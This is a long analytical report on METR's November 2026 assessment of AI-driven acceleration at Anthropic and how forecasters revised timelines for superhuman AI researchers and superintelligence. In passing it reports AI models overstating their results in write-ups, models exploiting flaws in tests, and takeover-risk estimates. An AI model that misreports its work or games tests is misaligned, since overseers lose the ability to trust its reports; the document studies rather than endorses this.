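The first separates algorithms from computing power. The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of training computation and algorithmic efficiency. Suppose each supplied half of the old pace, and training computation still grows as it did before. For the total pace to double, algorithms have to contribute 1.5 times the old total, which is three times their old contribution. If algorithms had supplied two-thirds of the old pace, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it.

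The second step separates the effect of research labour from that of computing power for experiments. Cotra assumed that the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of each, so multiplying labour by four only doubles the rate. To make algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast with no extra computing power, AI would have to multiply labour by 4 to 9.

The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, hiring and increases in computing power roughly made up for this. At the faster pace, researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, but the number of human researchers grows about as quickly as before, so the uplift has to keep rising to maintain that pace. Cotra concluded that after several months it might need to be about 10, though she thought much higher and much lower figures were plausible.

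Cotra compared a tenfold uplift to a bubble in which researchers experience ten days for every day that passes outside. This is worth much more than having ten times as many researchers, because a larger team has to divide up the work and keep everyone informed. She doubted that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

### How well the assumptions hold up

The answer is sensitive to METR's starting figure, which is uncertain. If progress is 1.4 times as fast as before and algorithms supplied half of the old pace, algorithms have to improve 1.8 times as fast, which requires a labour uplift of about 3.2. Taking METR's 80 percent literally also lowers the answer. With a pace of 2, other factors would already have raised the contribution of algorithms from 0.5 to 0.7, so AI would only have to raise it from 0.7 to 1.5, a factor of 2.1. That requires an initial uplift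 of about 4.6 instead of 9.

The weight given to labour makes an even bigger difference. The table shows the initial uplift needed under three assumptions. The weight of 0.55 comes from a model by Ryan Greenblatt, and the weight of one-third comes from the earlier argument that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research output.

| Labour's weight in research output | Uplift needed for algorithms to improve 2 times as fast | Uplift needed for 3 times as fast |
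|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 | 9 |
| One-third | 8 | 27 |

All three rows are based on the assumption that enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of experiments. If the elasticity were 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double the rate of algorithmic progress, and it would be almost impossible to reach METR's central estimates through AI labour alone. So if METR is right, and computing power for experiments has stayed on its old trend, the assessment is evidence against the view that a shortage of chips strictly limits software progress.

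Cotra's last step can be checked with *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Suppose efficiency used to double every six months and has improved 2.5 times as fast for the past three months. It has then doubled 1.25 times instead of 0.5 times. If *r* is 2, the uplift needed to keep up that pace has risen from 6.25 to about 10.5, close to Cotra's figure. If *r* is 1, it has risen to about 18. After six months at the faster pace, it would be about 18 even if *r* is 2. Ten is plausible, but only if returns to research are good or the acceleration from AI began just a few months ago.

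Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questioned the assumption that computing power for experiments stayed on its old trend. METR ruled out faster growth in the computation used to train models, but companies also use a lot of computing power to test ideas. If AI helps researchers produce more ideas worth testing, companies have a strong incentive to buy more computing power for those tests. Tadepalli calculated that if Anthropic increased its computing power for experiments in proportion to the uplift, AI's share of the acceleration would fall below 50 percent.

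Greenblatt's equation gives labour a weight of 0.55 and computing power a weight of 0.45. Because the weights add up to 1, multiplying both inputs by 2.5 makes algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast. Achieving the same speedup with labour alone would take 5.3 times as much labour. Labour accounts for only 55 percent of the combined effect, and 55 percent of METR's 80 percent is 44 percent.

The distinction between better AI and more computing power matters for predicting takeoff, even if AI caused the whole increase in the sense that Anthropic would not have wanted the extra computing power without it. A company can give better AI to all of its researchers in a day, but more chips have to come from factories or be taken from other uses. If progress has depended on both growing together, it will be harder to keep accelerating than Cotra's calculation implies. Tadepalli also concluded that policies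 limiting computing power for research would slow progress more than METR's 80 percent suggests.

### What employees say about their own speed

Cotra found some support for her tenfold figure in informal Slack polls at Anthropic, where employees voted with emoji on how much the best internal model sped up their work. The average answer in October was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A person can also be 12 times faster at a task without the company improving its models 12 times faster, because a quickly prepared experiment still has to wait for a training run and may fail.

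If an uplift of 12 were real, Cotra's assumptions would imply that algorithms were improving about 3.5 times as fast as before. With algorithms accounting for half of earlier progress, overall progress would be 2.2 times as fast, ignoring that ideas become harder to find. That agrees well with METR, but Cotra's calculation gives such a wide range of plausible answers that many poll results would have agreed with METR.

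The numbers in earlier surveys were lower but rose quickly. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Anthropic reported a median uplift of 2x among its heaviest users and a mean above 3x, according to a thread quoted by wunan on LessWrong. In the thread, the researcher Hjalmar Wijk said he suspected that the figures were inflated, and that if they were accurate, even *AI 2027* had underestimated progress.

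The average had reached 4 by April 2026. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses what such a number should mean. On one straightforward reading, Anthropic would be just as happy without AI if every technical employee could do four hours' work in each hour without getting tired. Few people answering a quick survey are likely to have that comparison in mind. They may think of the coding tasks AI helps with most, or count work they would never have bothered to do without it.

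For example, suppose an engineer spends half the day writing code and AI makes that part ten times faster. The engineer might truthfully report a tenfold speedup, but the whole day's work now takes 55 percent as long, an overall speedup of only about 1.8 times. An engineer who uses the spare time to draw twenty charts instead of two has produced more, but the extra eighteen may be worth very little.

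METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on this kind of evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to support its claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In its May review, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence inadequate. METR considered the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing of the questions a problem, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before fully automating it, which METR believed was happening by October.

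People are generally poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR's earlier research found a gap between the productivity gains programmers perceived and those they achieved, and a commenter in the LessWrong discussion cited it as a reason not to believe the Opus 4.5 figures. In May, METR (2026) surveyed people about the value of their work. On average, respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier research. A first look at what people had published suggested that the highest estimates were exaggerated.

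In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that coding models were speeding up the company's total progress by 15 to 20 percent, while the median employee in its survey reported being twice as productive. Both could be right on Cotra's assumptions. Doubling labour makes algorithms improve 1.4 times as fast, and if algorithms account for half of overall progress, the total speeds up by about 21 percent. The polls may therefore be a better guide to the direction of change than to its size. A rise from 2 to 12 within a year is hard to explain by optimism alone, unless employees became much more optimistic over the same period.

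### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic has also published a figure that doesn't depend on anyone's impression. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code as they did in 2021–2025. Elsewhere it compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024, but output per engineer was roughly constant from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

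Kwa (2026) tried to work out the labour uplift from this figure, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, called the conclusion a personal opinion that some colleagues disputed. Kwa's model divides a researcher's work into coding and everything else. In the version shown in METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output*, eight times as much code implies an uplift of 2.83.

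This is the square root of eight. It is the result when coding becomes eight times as productive and the other work becomes no more productive, if the two kinds of work matter equally and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1. Researchers then keep spending half their time on each.

The result barely changes with other elasticities. With an elasticity of 0.5, researchers respond to faster coding by moving time to their other work. To produce eight times as much code in less time, they must code about 23 times as fast, but the extra code is worth less to them, and the uplift is 2.75. With an elasticity of 2, they spend more time coding and need to code only 4.8 times as fast, and the uplift is 2.91.

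A reader of Kwa's post pointed out an extreme case, in which coding and other work have to go together in fixed proportions. If coding became instantaneous, a researcher who had spent half the day on it could at most double the other work, and would need only twice as much code. If the researcher produced eight times as much, most of the additional code would be unnecessary. That could well happen when code takes almost no effort to write, so Kwa's figure, like Anthropic's, could be too high.

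On Cotra's assumptions, Kwa's uplift of 2.83 would make algorithms improve about 1.7 times as fast. Overall progress would then be about 1.3 times as fast if algorithms supplied half of it. Kwa's estimate covers the spring of 2026 and counts only coding agents, so it doesn't contradict a higher figure for October. But for the uplift to reach Cotra's 10 by then, AI would need to have become much better at helping with coding within a few months, or to have started speeding up most of the other work too.

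### When AI has to do the research alone

Other experiments suggest that AI is still weak at much of that other work. In October 2026, Epoch AI described a direct test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Two models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent.

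Both models' write-ups also overstated their results. Even with better ideas, the models would be less useful because someone would have to check each claim. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They had also already been exposed to the human method, so their results are little evidence of whether they could invent such a method themselves.

Kirgis and colleagues used a different test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave AI agents ample resources and the central questions of two papers that researchers had written but not yet published. The agents could not look up the answers, and the researchers who had written the papers were unusually well placed to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers rejected both pieces of research. A post about the experiment, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended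 AI research*, attributes the failures to a lack of creativity and judgement. It also warns that if AI overcomes these weaknesses, other bottlenecks could appear that nobody has noticed because they aren't yet slowing research.

Each experiment is small. Epoch AI's main result comes from two models and one method, and Kirgis and colleagues tested two research questions. But both found that agents were much better at building and running experiments than at producing a worthwhile new idea.

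### How both results can be true

METR estimated how fast people working with AI improve models, whereas Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues tested AI without human guidance. AI can greatly speed up research even if it has no good ideas of its own. Suppose a researcher thinks of 50 ideas a month, and one in 25 works. If each idea takes two working days to implement, the researcher can test about ten a month and will find 0.4 improvements on average. If an agent can implement each idea in an hour, and there are enough chips, the researcher can test all 50 and find two improvements on average. Progress is then five times as fast, even though every idea came from a person. One of Anthropic's researchers described something close to this to METR.

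The models were also different. Fable 5 is well behind Anthropic's latest public models, and the company's employees use unreleased ones that may be better still. METR measured the acceleration on well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to train AI for. A company could quickly improve its models on these tasks by building more training tasks and running more experiments, without inventing a fundamentally new method.

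The experiments are harder to reconcile with a labour uplift of 10. By Amdahl's law, someone who spends a fifth of the day choosing questions and interpreting results can become at most five times as fast unless AI helps with those tasks too. An uplift of 10 requires the part that AI doesn't speed up to be less than a tenth of the original work. The limit is looser if researchers can make up for poorer choices by trying more things. Davidson's 2023 formula allows for some of this substitution, and it implies that AI must have taken over between 54 and 90 percent of the tasks for output to increase tenfold.

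AI may therefore be helping with choice and interpretation more than the experiments suggest, since it can be useful to a researcher even if nine out of ten of its suggestions are bad. Or the uplift may be nearer 3 to 5, and hiring, extra computing power for experiments or a slow earlier period could explain the rest of the acceleration. METR's public evidence is compatible with both explanations.

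The two explanations predict different things for 2027. If human judgement takes up about a tenth of the work and AI can't speed it up, the uplift can't go much above 10, and Anthropic's pace should level off even as its models get better at coding. If AI is starting to take over the judgement too, that limit doesn't apply, and the pace should keep rising.

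## November 2026: how researchers revised their forecasts, and why some did not

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. Within two weeks, several prominent forecasters had moved up their dates for AI that surpasses human researchers, and a few thought superintelligence could arrive within a year. Others who knew of the findings barely changed their forecasts. Some of the apparent disagreement arises because people chose different milestones. AI that can run AI research is a narrower achievement than AI that outdoes every human expert.

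### The AI Futures Project's update

The AI Futures Project published the most detailed revision on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's report implied a 1.7-times speedup from AI. Dividing METR's central estimate of the pace with AI (2) by its estimate without AI (about 1.2) gives roughly the same figure.

Lifland and colleagues had not expected a speedup this large. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. In August they had also written that their timelines had become only slightly shorter, and that better methods had made them somewhat more confident. The speedup is about five months ahead of the story in *AI 2027*, although in August the group had found that events were moving only 70 to 90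 percent as fast as in the story. That earlier finding covered many kinds of prediction, while the November comparison covers only how much AI speeds up AI research.

The update focuses on the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50 percent chance that SAR would arrive before 2029. In November, every forecaster in the group expected it to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, would arrive before 2028.

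They used six methods to estimate when SAR would arrive.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments and judging results | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much research uplift each extra ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
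| Tom Davidson's simple model, which gives superintelligence in about a year if a software intelligence explosion happens | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the group's own model and keep only the simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The easiest method to follow is based on research taste, which the group measures in standard deviations of ability among human researchers. In the group's model, as Ron Bodkin notes in a LessWrong post, AI gains three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. In the middle case among the simulations that match METR's estimate, AI had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. At twice the 2025 pace, it would gain three standard deviations in six months, and by March 2027 it would have better taste than all but about one in 740 researchers. That is close to the February date from the last method, which also allows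 for progress to keep speeding up.

The last method gives later dates if the simulations must also match a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most simulations that reach 1.7 in November. The latest date in the table, mid-2028, comes from employees' estimates of their own productivity. Lifland and colleagues thought these estimates might be too high, which would make the date later, but they also suspected that uplift would grow faster than the exponential curve they used.

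The agreement between the methods offers limited reassurance, because most of them use recent data from Anthropic and several ignore any further speedup from automation. Keeping only the simulations that reach 1.7 also treats an uncertain estimate as a fact. METR would not have been surprised if the overall pace were only 1.3 times the old one. Suppose someone still trusted the August forecast, which gave a 4 percent chance of a speedup of at least 1.7, and thought METR's result was five times as likely with a speedup that large as with a smaller one. They should then raise that chance to only about 17 percent. Accepting 1.7 as the best estimate requires giving up trust in the August model, as its creators largely did.

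They could not say with confidence what was wrong with it. They considered changing its inputs and structure, but called the analysis highly preliminary. One of their leading explanations concerns the coding done by AI just short of an Automated Coder. It may be relevant that the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*, largely because it expected AI to speed up research less before that point. If METR is right, that revision went in the wrong direction.

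### Christiano's forecast and his case for a slow takeoff

Christiano, the best-known defender of slow takeoff, now heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board. Speaking as a private citizen, he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that he saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if AI development did not slow. By superintelligence he meant systems much better than people at almost everything, which people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. In 2022 he had put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at 25 percent.

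Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10 percent than 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if developers went ahead at full speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, says he gives a 50 percent chance of disaster if companies go as fast as they can. If there were a one-third chance of superintelligence within the year and an even chance that it went badly, the risk for the year would be about one in six, which is consistent with his full-speed estimate of significantly above 10 percent.

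*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the board member changed his estimate partly because of METR's finding and the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, a week before the interview was published, he had called an AI takeover a high risk within three years.

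Mowshowitz remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have given a very similar picture in 2016. That is a fair description of Christiano's views on self-improvement, and the systems METR studied look like the mediocre self-improvers he expected to come first.

His expectations about the economy have fared worse. On the slow view he described in 2023, AI would first earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue is $81 billion, and even sevenfold growth in a year would leave it below $600 billion. Superintelligence that arrived by November 2027 and quickly transformed the economy would therefore be a fast takeoff by his own standard, and very probably by the growth test too. The takeoff could still count as slow by the growth test if superintelligence took years to affect output and growth rose through 20 and then 50 percent in the meantime.

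This is a smaller reversal than it seems, because Christiano had already raised his probability of a fast takeoff, as the growth test defines it, to between 40 and 50 percent. His new forecast also leaves a two-thirds chance that superintelligence takes longer than a year.

### Patel's argument from mathematics

Patel, who interviewed him, had published a revised forecast three days earlier in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). He wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thought it could plausibly come in 2027.

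Mathematics convinced Patel more than anything else. In 2023 language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won olympiad gold, and in 2026 a system solved one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel answered that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

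Patel thinks the ability matters even less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so they value an idea such as group theory more than a long list of solved conjectures. AI companies mainly want methods that make training more efficient or models smarter, whether or not anyone understands why they work. Patel gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that people could have invented it two years earlier, since many already knew how useful its central mechanism was. An AI that persistently combined known ideas might have found it sooner.

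The comparison with mathematics is imperfect because a computer can easily check a proof, while a new training method may look good in a small experiment and fail in a large one. In Epoch AI's October test, two strong models fell far short of a recent human method. Patel's argument explains why AI research might progress as mathematics has, but most of the evidence that this has begun comes from inside the companies.

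Some of that evidence is ambiguous. Patel cites OpenAI's report that the tenth of its researchers who use AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to more than $7,000 over the summer. That shows how much they value the agents, but it measures research input, not output. He also cites Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" more than 26 percent of the company's AI research, up from under 1 percent in February. If the odds kept growing at that rate, Claude would lead more than 90 percent by February 2027.

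### More cautious revisions

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of these changes but not their full size. He thought SAR was somewhat less likely than not to arrive in 2027. He would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slowed AI down. He worried that some people had begun to treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it was only a possibility.

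Mowshowitz also thought many of the revisions were overdue. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months, and he asked what people had expected METR to find. If he is right, people learned less in November than the size of their revisions suggests. The revisions may still have been reasonable, since an outside assessment is better evidence than a company's account of itself. Others revised their forecasts in the same direction without giving exact odds. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), for example, wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that monumental changes might well happen within months rather than years.

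### Kokotajlo and Erdil

On 27 November Patel (2026) published *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. The two agreed about much more than Patel had expected. They disagreed mainly about the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent and Erdil at around 20 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

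Erdil traced the gap to the idea of a software intelligence explosion that would fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. He thought the evidence was too weak to give such an explosion more than a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years.

Kokotajlo thought companies were slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029. Progress would then probably accelerate greatly. He expected this to remove many of the weaknesses of today's systems relatively quickly, including their need for so much data.

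Erdil's two numbers make sense together if there are two routes to very powerful AI. A 20 percent chance over about two years is roughly 10 percent a year. If one treats full automation and AI beyond any expert as the same milestone, a median of 2040 implies only about 4 percent a year after 2028. On this reading, Erdil thinks the software feedback loop will probably either produce very powerful AI soon or be too weak to do so, in which case progress will depend on the slower growth of chips, data and robots.

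A 20 percent chance is still high for an event of this size, and both men thought their probabilities were not hugely different. Erdil's median of 2040 also allows for fast progress before then. He expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online games store, and control robots doing simple jobs such as folding laundry at about human speed. Seeing those abilities next year would therefore not be evidence against his forecast.

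| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | Somewhat below 50 percent in 2027 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | About one-third within a year |
| Patel | AI equal to the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI equal to the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
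| Kokotajlo | AI beyond any human expert | Above 50 percent before 2029 |
| Erdil | AI beyond any human expert | About 20 percent before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Lifland and colleagues, Christiano and Mowshowitz all stated that their forecasts could change if companies or governments deliberately slowed AI down.

### Naam's case that the feedback loop is too weak

In September, before METR's report, Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam accepts that AI already helps improve AI, and expects extremely rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology. But he disputes that the process would run away, even if AI did all the research.

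Naam estimates that the present loop, in which AI helps improve AI, has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would be self-sustaining. In the simplest version of such a loop, each improvement leads to another that is a fixed fraction of its size. At a strength of 0.2, if people improve AI by 10 percent, that leads to a further 2 percent, then 0.4 percent, and the total levels off at about 12.5 percent, a quarter more than people achieved themselves.

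Naam's estimate is far more pessimistic than most published estimates of *r*, which has a similar threshold at 1. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate was 1.2. Even if a fixed supply of computing power cut that to a third, it would still be 0.4, twice the top of Naam's range. The comparison shows how much depends on the way researchers reduce the same history of AI progress to a single number, but it doesn't show that Naam is wrong, because the measures are not identical. Naam acknowledged that he might be wrong, pointed out that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI, and called for better data.

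Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, reduces Naam's case to four arguments:

- AI can still automate only short pieces of the research process.
- Each gain in AI's ability speeds up research by less than the last.
- Keeping progress accelerating takes exponentially more chips and money.
- The rate of AI progress shows no sign of accelerating.

METR's report contradicts the last of these arguments for Anthropic, unless the apparent acceleration comes from how its benchmark index is built. It does not refute the other three. In a later post, Naam added that large swarms of agents are less effective than many people think, which matters because most accounts of an intelligence explosion involve millions of AI researchers working in parallel.

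The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas made a related argument in November. According to Smith, they accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They also fitted an economic model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. If they are right, Anthropic could double its pace for a while by spending much more, then slow down again when its budget stopped growing. The sevenfold rise in agent use among OpenAI's heaviest users, which Patel treats as a sign of acceleration, fits this argument just as well.

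### Why automating tasks may not automate research

Narayanan responded to the Anthropic chart showing how much research Claude leads. He argued that handing tasks to AI is different from automating them, that automating tasks is different from automating the whole process, and that none of these guarantees faster progress. The share at the chart's higher level of automation, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, was still zero.

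Narayanan expects AI to change research much as it has changed software engineering. Many teams now have AI write almost all their code. They ship software moderately faster but still need engineers, and it is unclear whether the software has become much better for its users. He thinks researchers can hand over any task they understand well enough to specify, and will be left with the work between tasks, which is hard to define but still essential.

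Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine learning conference in July that AI would behave like a normal technology unless something such as recursive self-improvement caused a break with the past. He thought people should take that possibility seriously, but that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. A company could therefore reach SAR without proving him wrong about most jobs.

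### Whether the data for other skills exists

Reed argues that AI needs practice and that AI companies lack the data for most kinds of work. His argument is a reason to expect a long gap between SAR and TED-AI. He compares training a model on writing about a job to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. One company that builds practice tasks for AI has described an engineer spending a week on each task to fix a single weakness in a leading model. Progress made this way looks piecemeal, and Reed sees no reason why automating AI research would suddenly change that.

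Reed gives two reasons to doubt that AI researchers could simulate the missing experience. First, an AI shut inside a data centre could not easily tell whether its successor had improved at a skill that neither had ever used in the real world. Second, even in programming, where checking is comparatively easy, software maintainers would reject almost half of the AI-written changes that automatic graders accept on one well-known benchmark. This is the Goodhart problem in his title, which is that a measure stops being a good measure when people aim at it.

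Reed's other reason is more fundamental but, he admits, more speculative. It is that some information comes into existence only when people act. Nobody knows what customers will pay for a new product until someone offers it, so no simulation can contain the answer. An AI that learned quickly on the job might overcome this problem, but Reed doubts that researchers could perfect one without a wide range of real problems to test it on. He concludes that AI companies will have to master one industry after another or persuade customers to share their data. He still thinks that in fifty years the world will almost certainly look nothing like today's.

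In May Reed counted Patel as an ally, because Patel had argued that AI would need to be widely deployed before it could become superintelligent. By November Patel was defending the opposite conclusion. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answered a reader who used AI at work every day and saw nothing like what Patel described. Patel agreed that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, but he argued that it only has to become very good at one narrow job, AI research. It could then make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and the resulting systems would be good at much more than research.

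Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that defining a good measure of progress is most of the work of building AGI. Patel replied that good measures already exist. Developers can test how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. Methods that raise such scores also tend to work on other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it proved just as useful for generating text and images.

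Patel had also paid for an experiment that compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the models' improvement than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers learned to filter it and to generate synthetic data. They needed no expertise in medicine, law or any other field to do this, so Patel thinks automated researchers could do it too.

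This is a good answer to Wu but only a partial one to Reed, who also thinks that data has driven most of the progress. Filtering improves a collection of existing text, but it can't recover records that nobody made, such as those of the thousands of small decisions involved in running a company. Patel reports a different reply from Christiano, who thinks that an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could still have abilities that left people little chance of competing with it. That may be enough for takeover risk, since an AI could be dangerous without matching human experts at every job.

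### A model in which one kind of judgement improves slowly

Bodkin quantified this disagreement in a LessWrong post published on 18 November. With help from Claude Fable 5.2, Bodkin adapted the AI Futures Project's approach to model progress in three steps. Researchers first find an improvement in small experiments. They then try it at full scale, where only part of the gain remains, a share Bodkin calls "transfer". Finally, some of the measured gain improves performance on real work, depending on what Bodkin calls "validity".

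Suppose a new training method improves a score by 10 percent in small experiments. If 60 percent of that gain transfers to the full-scale model, its score improves by 6 percent, and if half of that reflects real ability, users get a 3 percent improvement. Better judgement could raise transfer to 100 percent, but users would still get only 5 percent unless validity, the share of the gain that reflects real ability, also improved.

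AI can practise predicting transfer, because a full-scale run eventually shows whether the prediction was right. Validity is harder to learn because researchers can't measure it easily, models may exploit flaws in the tests, and the best evidence comes from real-world use. Bodkin therefore assumes that AI's judgement about validity improves by only 0.5 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, while its judgement about transfer improves by 3, as in the AI Futures Project's model.

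| Improvement in judging validity, per year of progress at the 2025 pace | TED-AI arrives |
|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | June 2027 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | February 2029 |

This one change, which has AI learn this kind of judgement at a sixth of the speed, delays TED-AI by twenty months. Counting from the date of the post, the wait grows from about seven months to 27, or roughly fourfold. It doesn't grow sixfold because other improvements keep speeding up progress in the meantime. The model also assumes that computing power grows about 2.8-fold a year regardless of how well AI does.

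The figure of 0.5 is an assumption. If AI's judgement about validity hardly improved without real-world use, as Reed's argument suggests, the delay would be longer. But the example shows that someone can accept METR's estimate and most of the AI Futures Project's reasoning and still expect TED-AI a year or two later than the group does, though that delay is far shorter than the decades a sceptic might hope for.

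### Prior odds, surveys and track records

Some people remained sceptical for a more general reason. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Williams (2026) defends what he calls responsible scepticism. A responsible sceptic accepts that AI is improving rapidly and doesn't assume that human abilities depend on something no machine could copy. But such a sceptic doubts that AI will soon automate its own development, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very shortly afterwards.

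Williams starts from the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. If someone first put the chance of superintelligence within a year at 1 percent, raising it to Christiano's one-third would require evidence about fifty times as likely if superintelligence was coming in that time as if it wasn't. All three predictions also have to come true. If each has a 50 percent chance, assuming the ones before it hold, the chance of all three is 12.5 percent.

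Williams thinks none of the sceptical arguments is decisive. The best of them dispute how fast and how far AI will go, but not its general direction. He also concedes that the people he disagrees with have often forecast better than their critics. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with a record of accurate prediction, gave only a 2.3 percent chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

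In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with actual progress over the 18 months up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. For the most part, only company leaders overestimated it, and only slightly. Todd suggests that readers would have done well to expect whatever these leaders promised in six months to take six to eighteen. This record is a reason to distrust forecasts of a slowdown, but people still directed AI research during the period it covers, so it can't show who is right about what happens once they no longer do.

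Broad surveys of researchers give a more sceptical but older picture. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) cites a March 2025 survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. It found that 76 percent thought scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. The survey came before AI's olympiad gold, the coding agents of late 2025 and everything METR saw at Anthropic. Respondents who doubted scaling could also still have expected early AGI, if they thought researchers, or AI itself, would find a better approach within a few years. The people who published new forecasts in November 2026 are not a representative sample, because those whose views had barely changed had less reason to write about them.

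### The disagreements that drive the dates

- **Whether the pace at Anthropic will keep rising.** A pace that stays at twice the old one brings SAR closer. The very early dates, such as February 2027, depend on further acceleration as AI takes over more of the research.
- **Whether judgement improves as fast as coding.** Bodkin's example suggests that slow progress in one part of it could move TED-AI by nearly two years. More tests like Epoch AI's, with training methods the models have never seen, would help to measure this.
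- **Whether better software alone can sustain the feedback loop.** Erdil and Kokotajlo differ mainly on this. If Naam is right, the loop is far too weak, and even fully automated research would not cause an explosion.
- **Whether skill at AI research carries over to other work.** Patel expects other abilities to follow within about a year. Reed expects them to wait for deployment, industry by industry, so SAR could arrive in 2027 and TED-AI much later.
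- **How quickly the physical world would change afterwards.** Cotra suspects that many people with short AGI timelines are relaxed about the risks because they expect this stage to be very slow. METR's report has no bearing on it.
- **How much weight to give the outside view.** Williams starts from the rarity of such transformations in history, while Todd's comparison suggests that forecasters who expected slower progress have recently done worse.

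## What a near arrival would imply for markets, companies and governments

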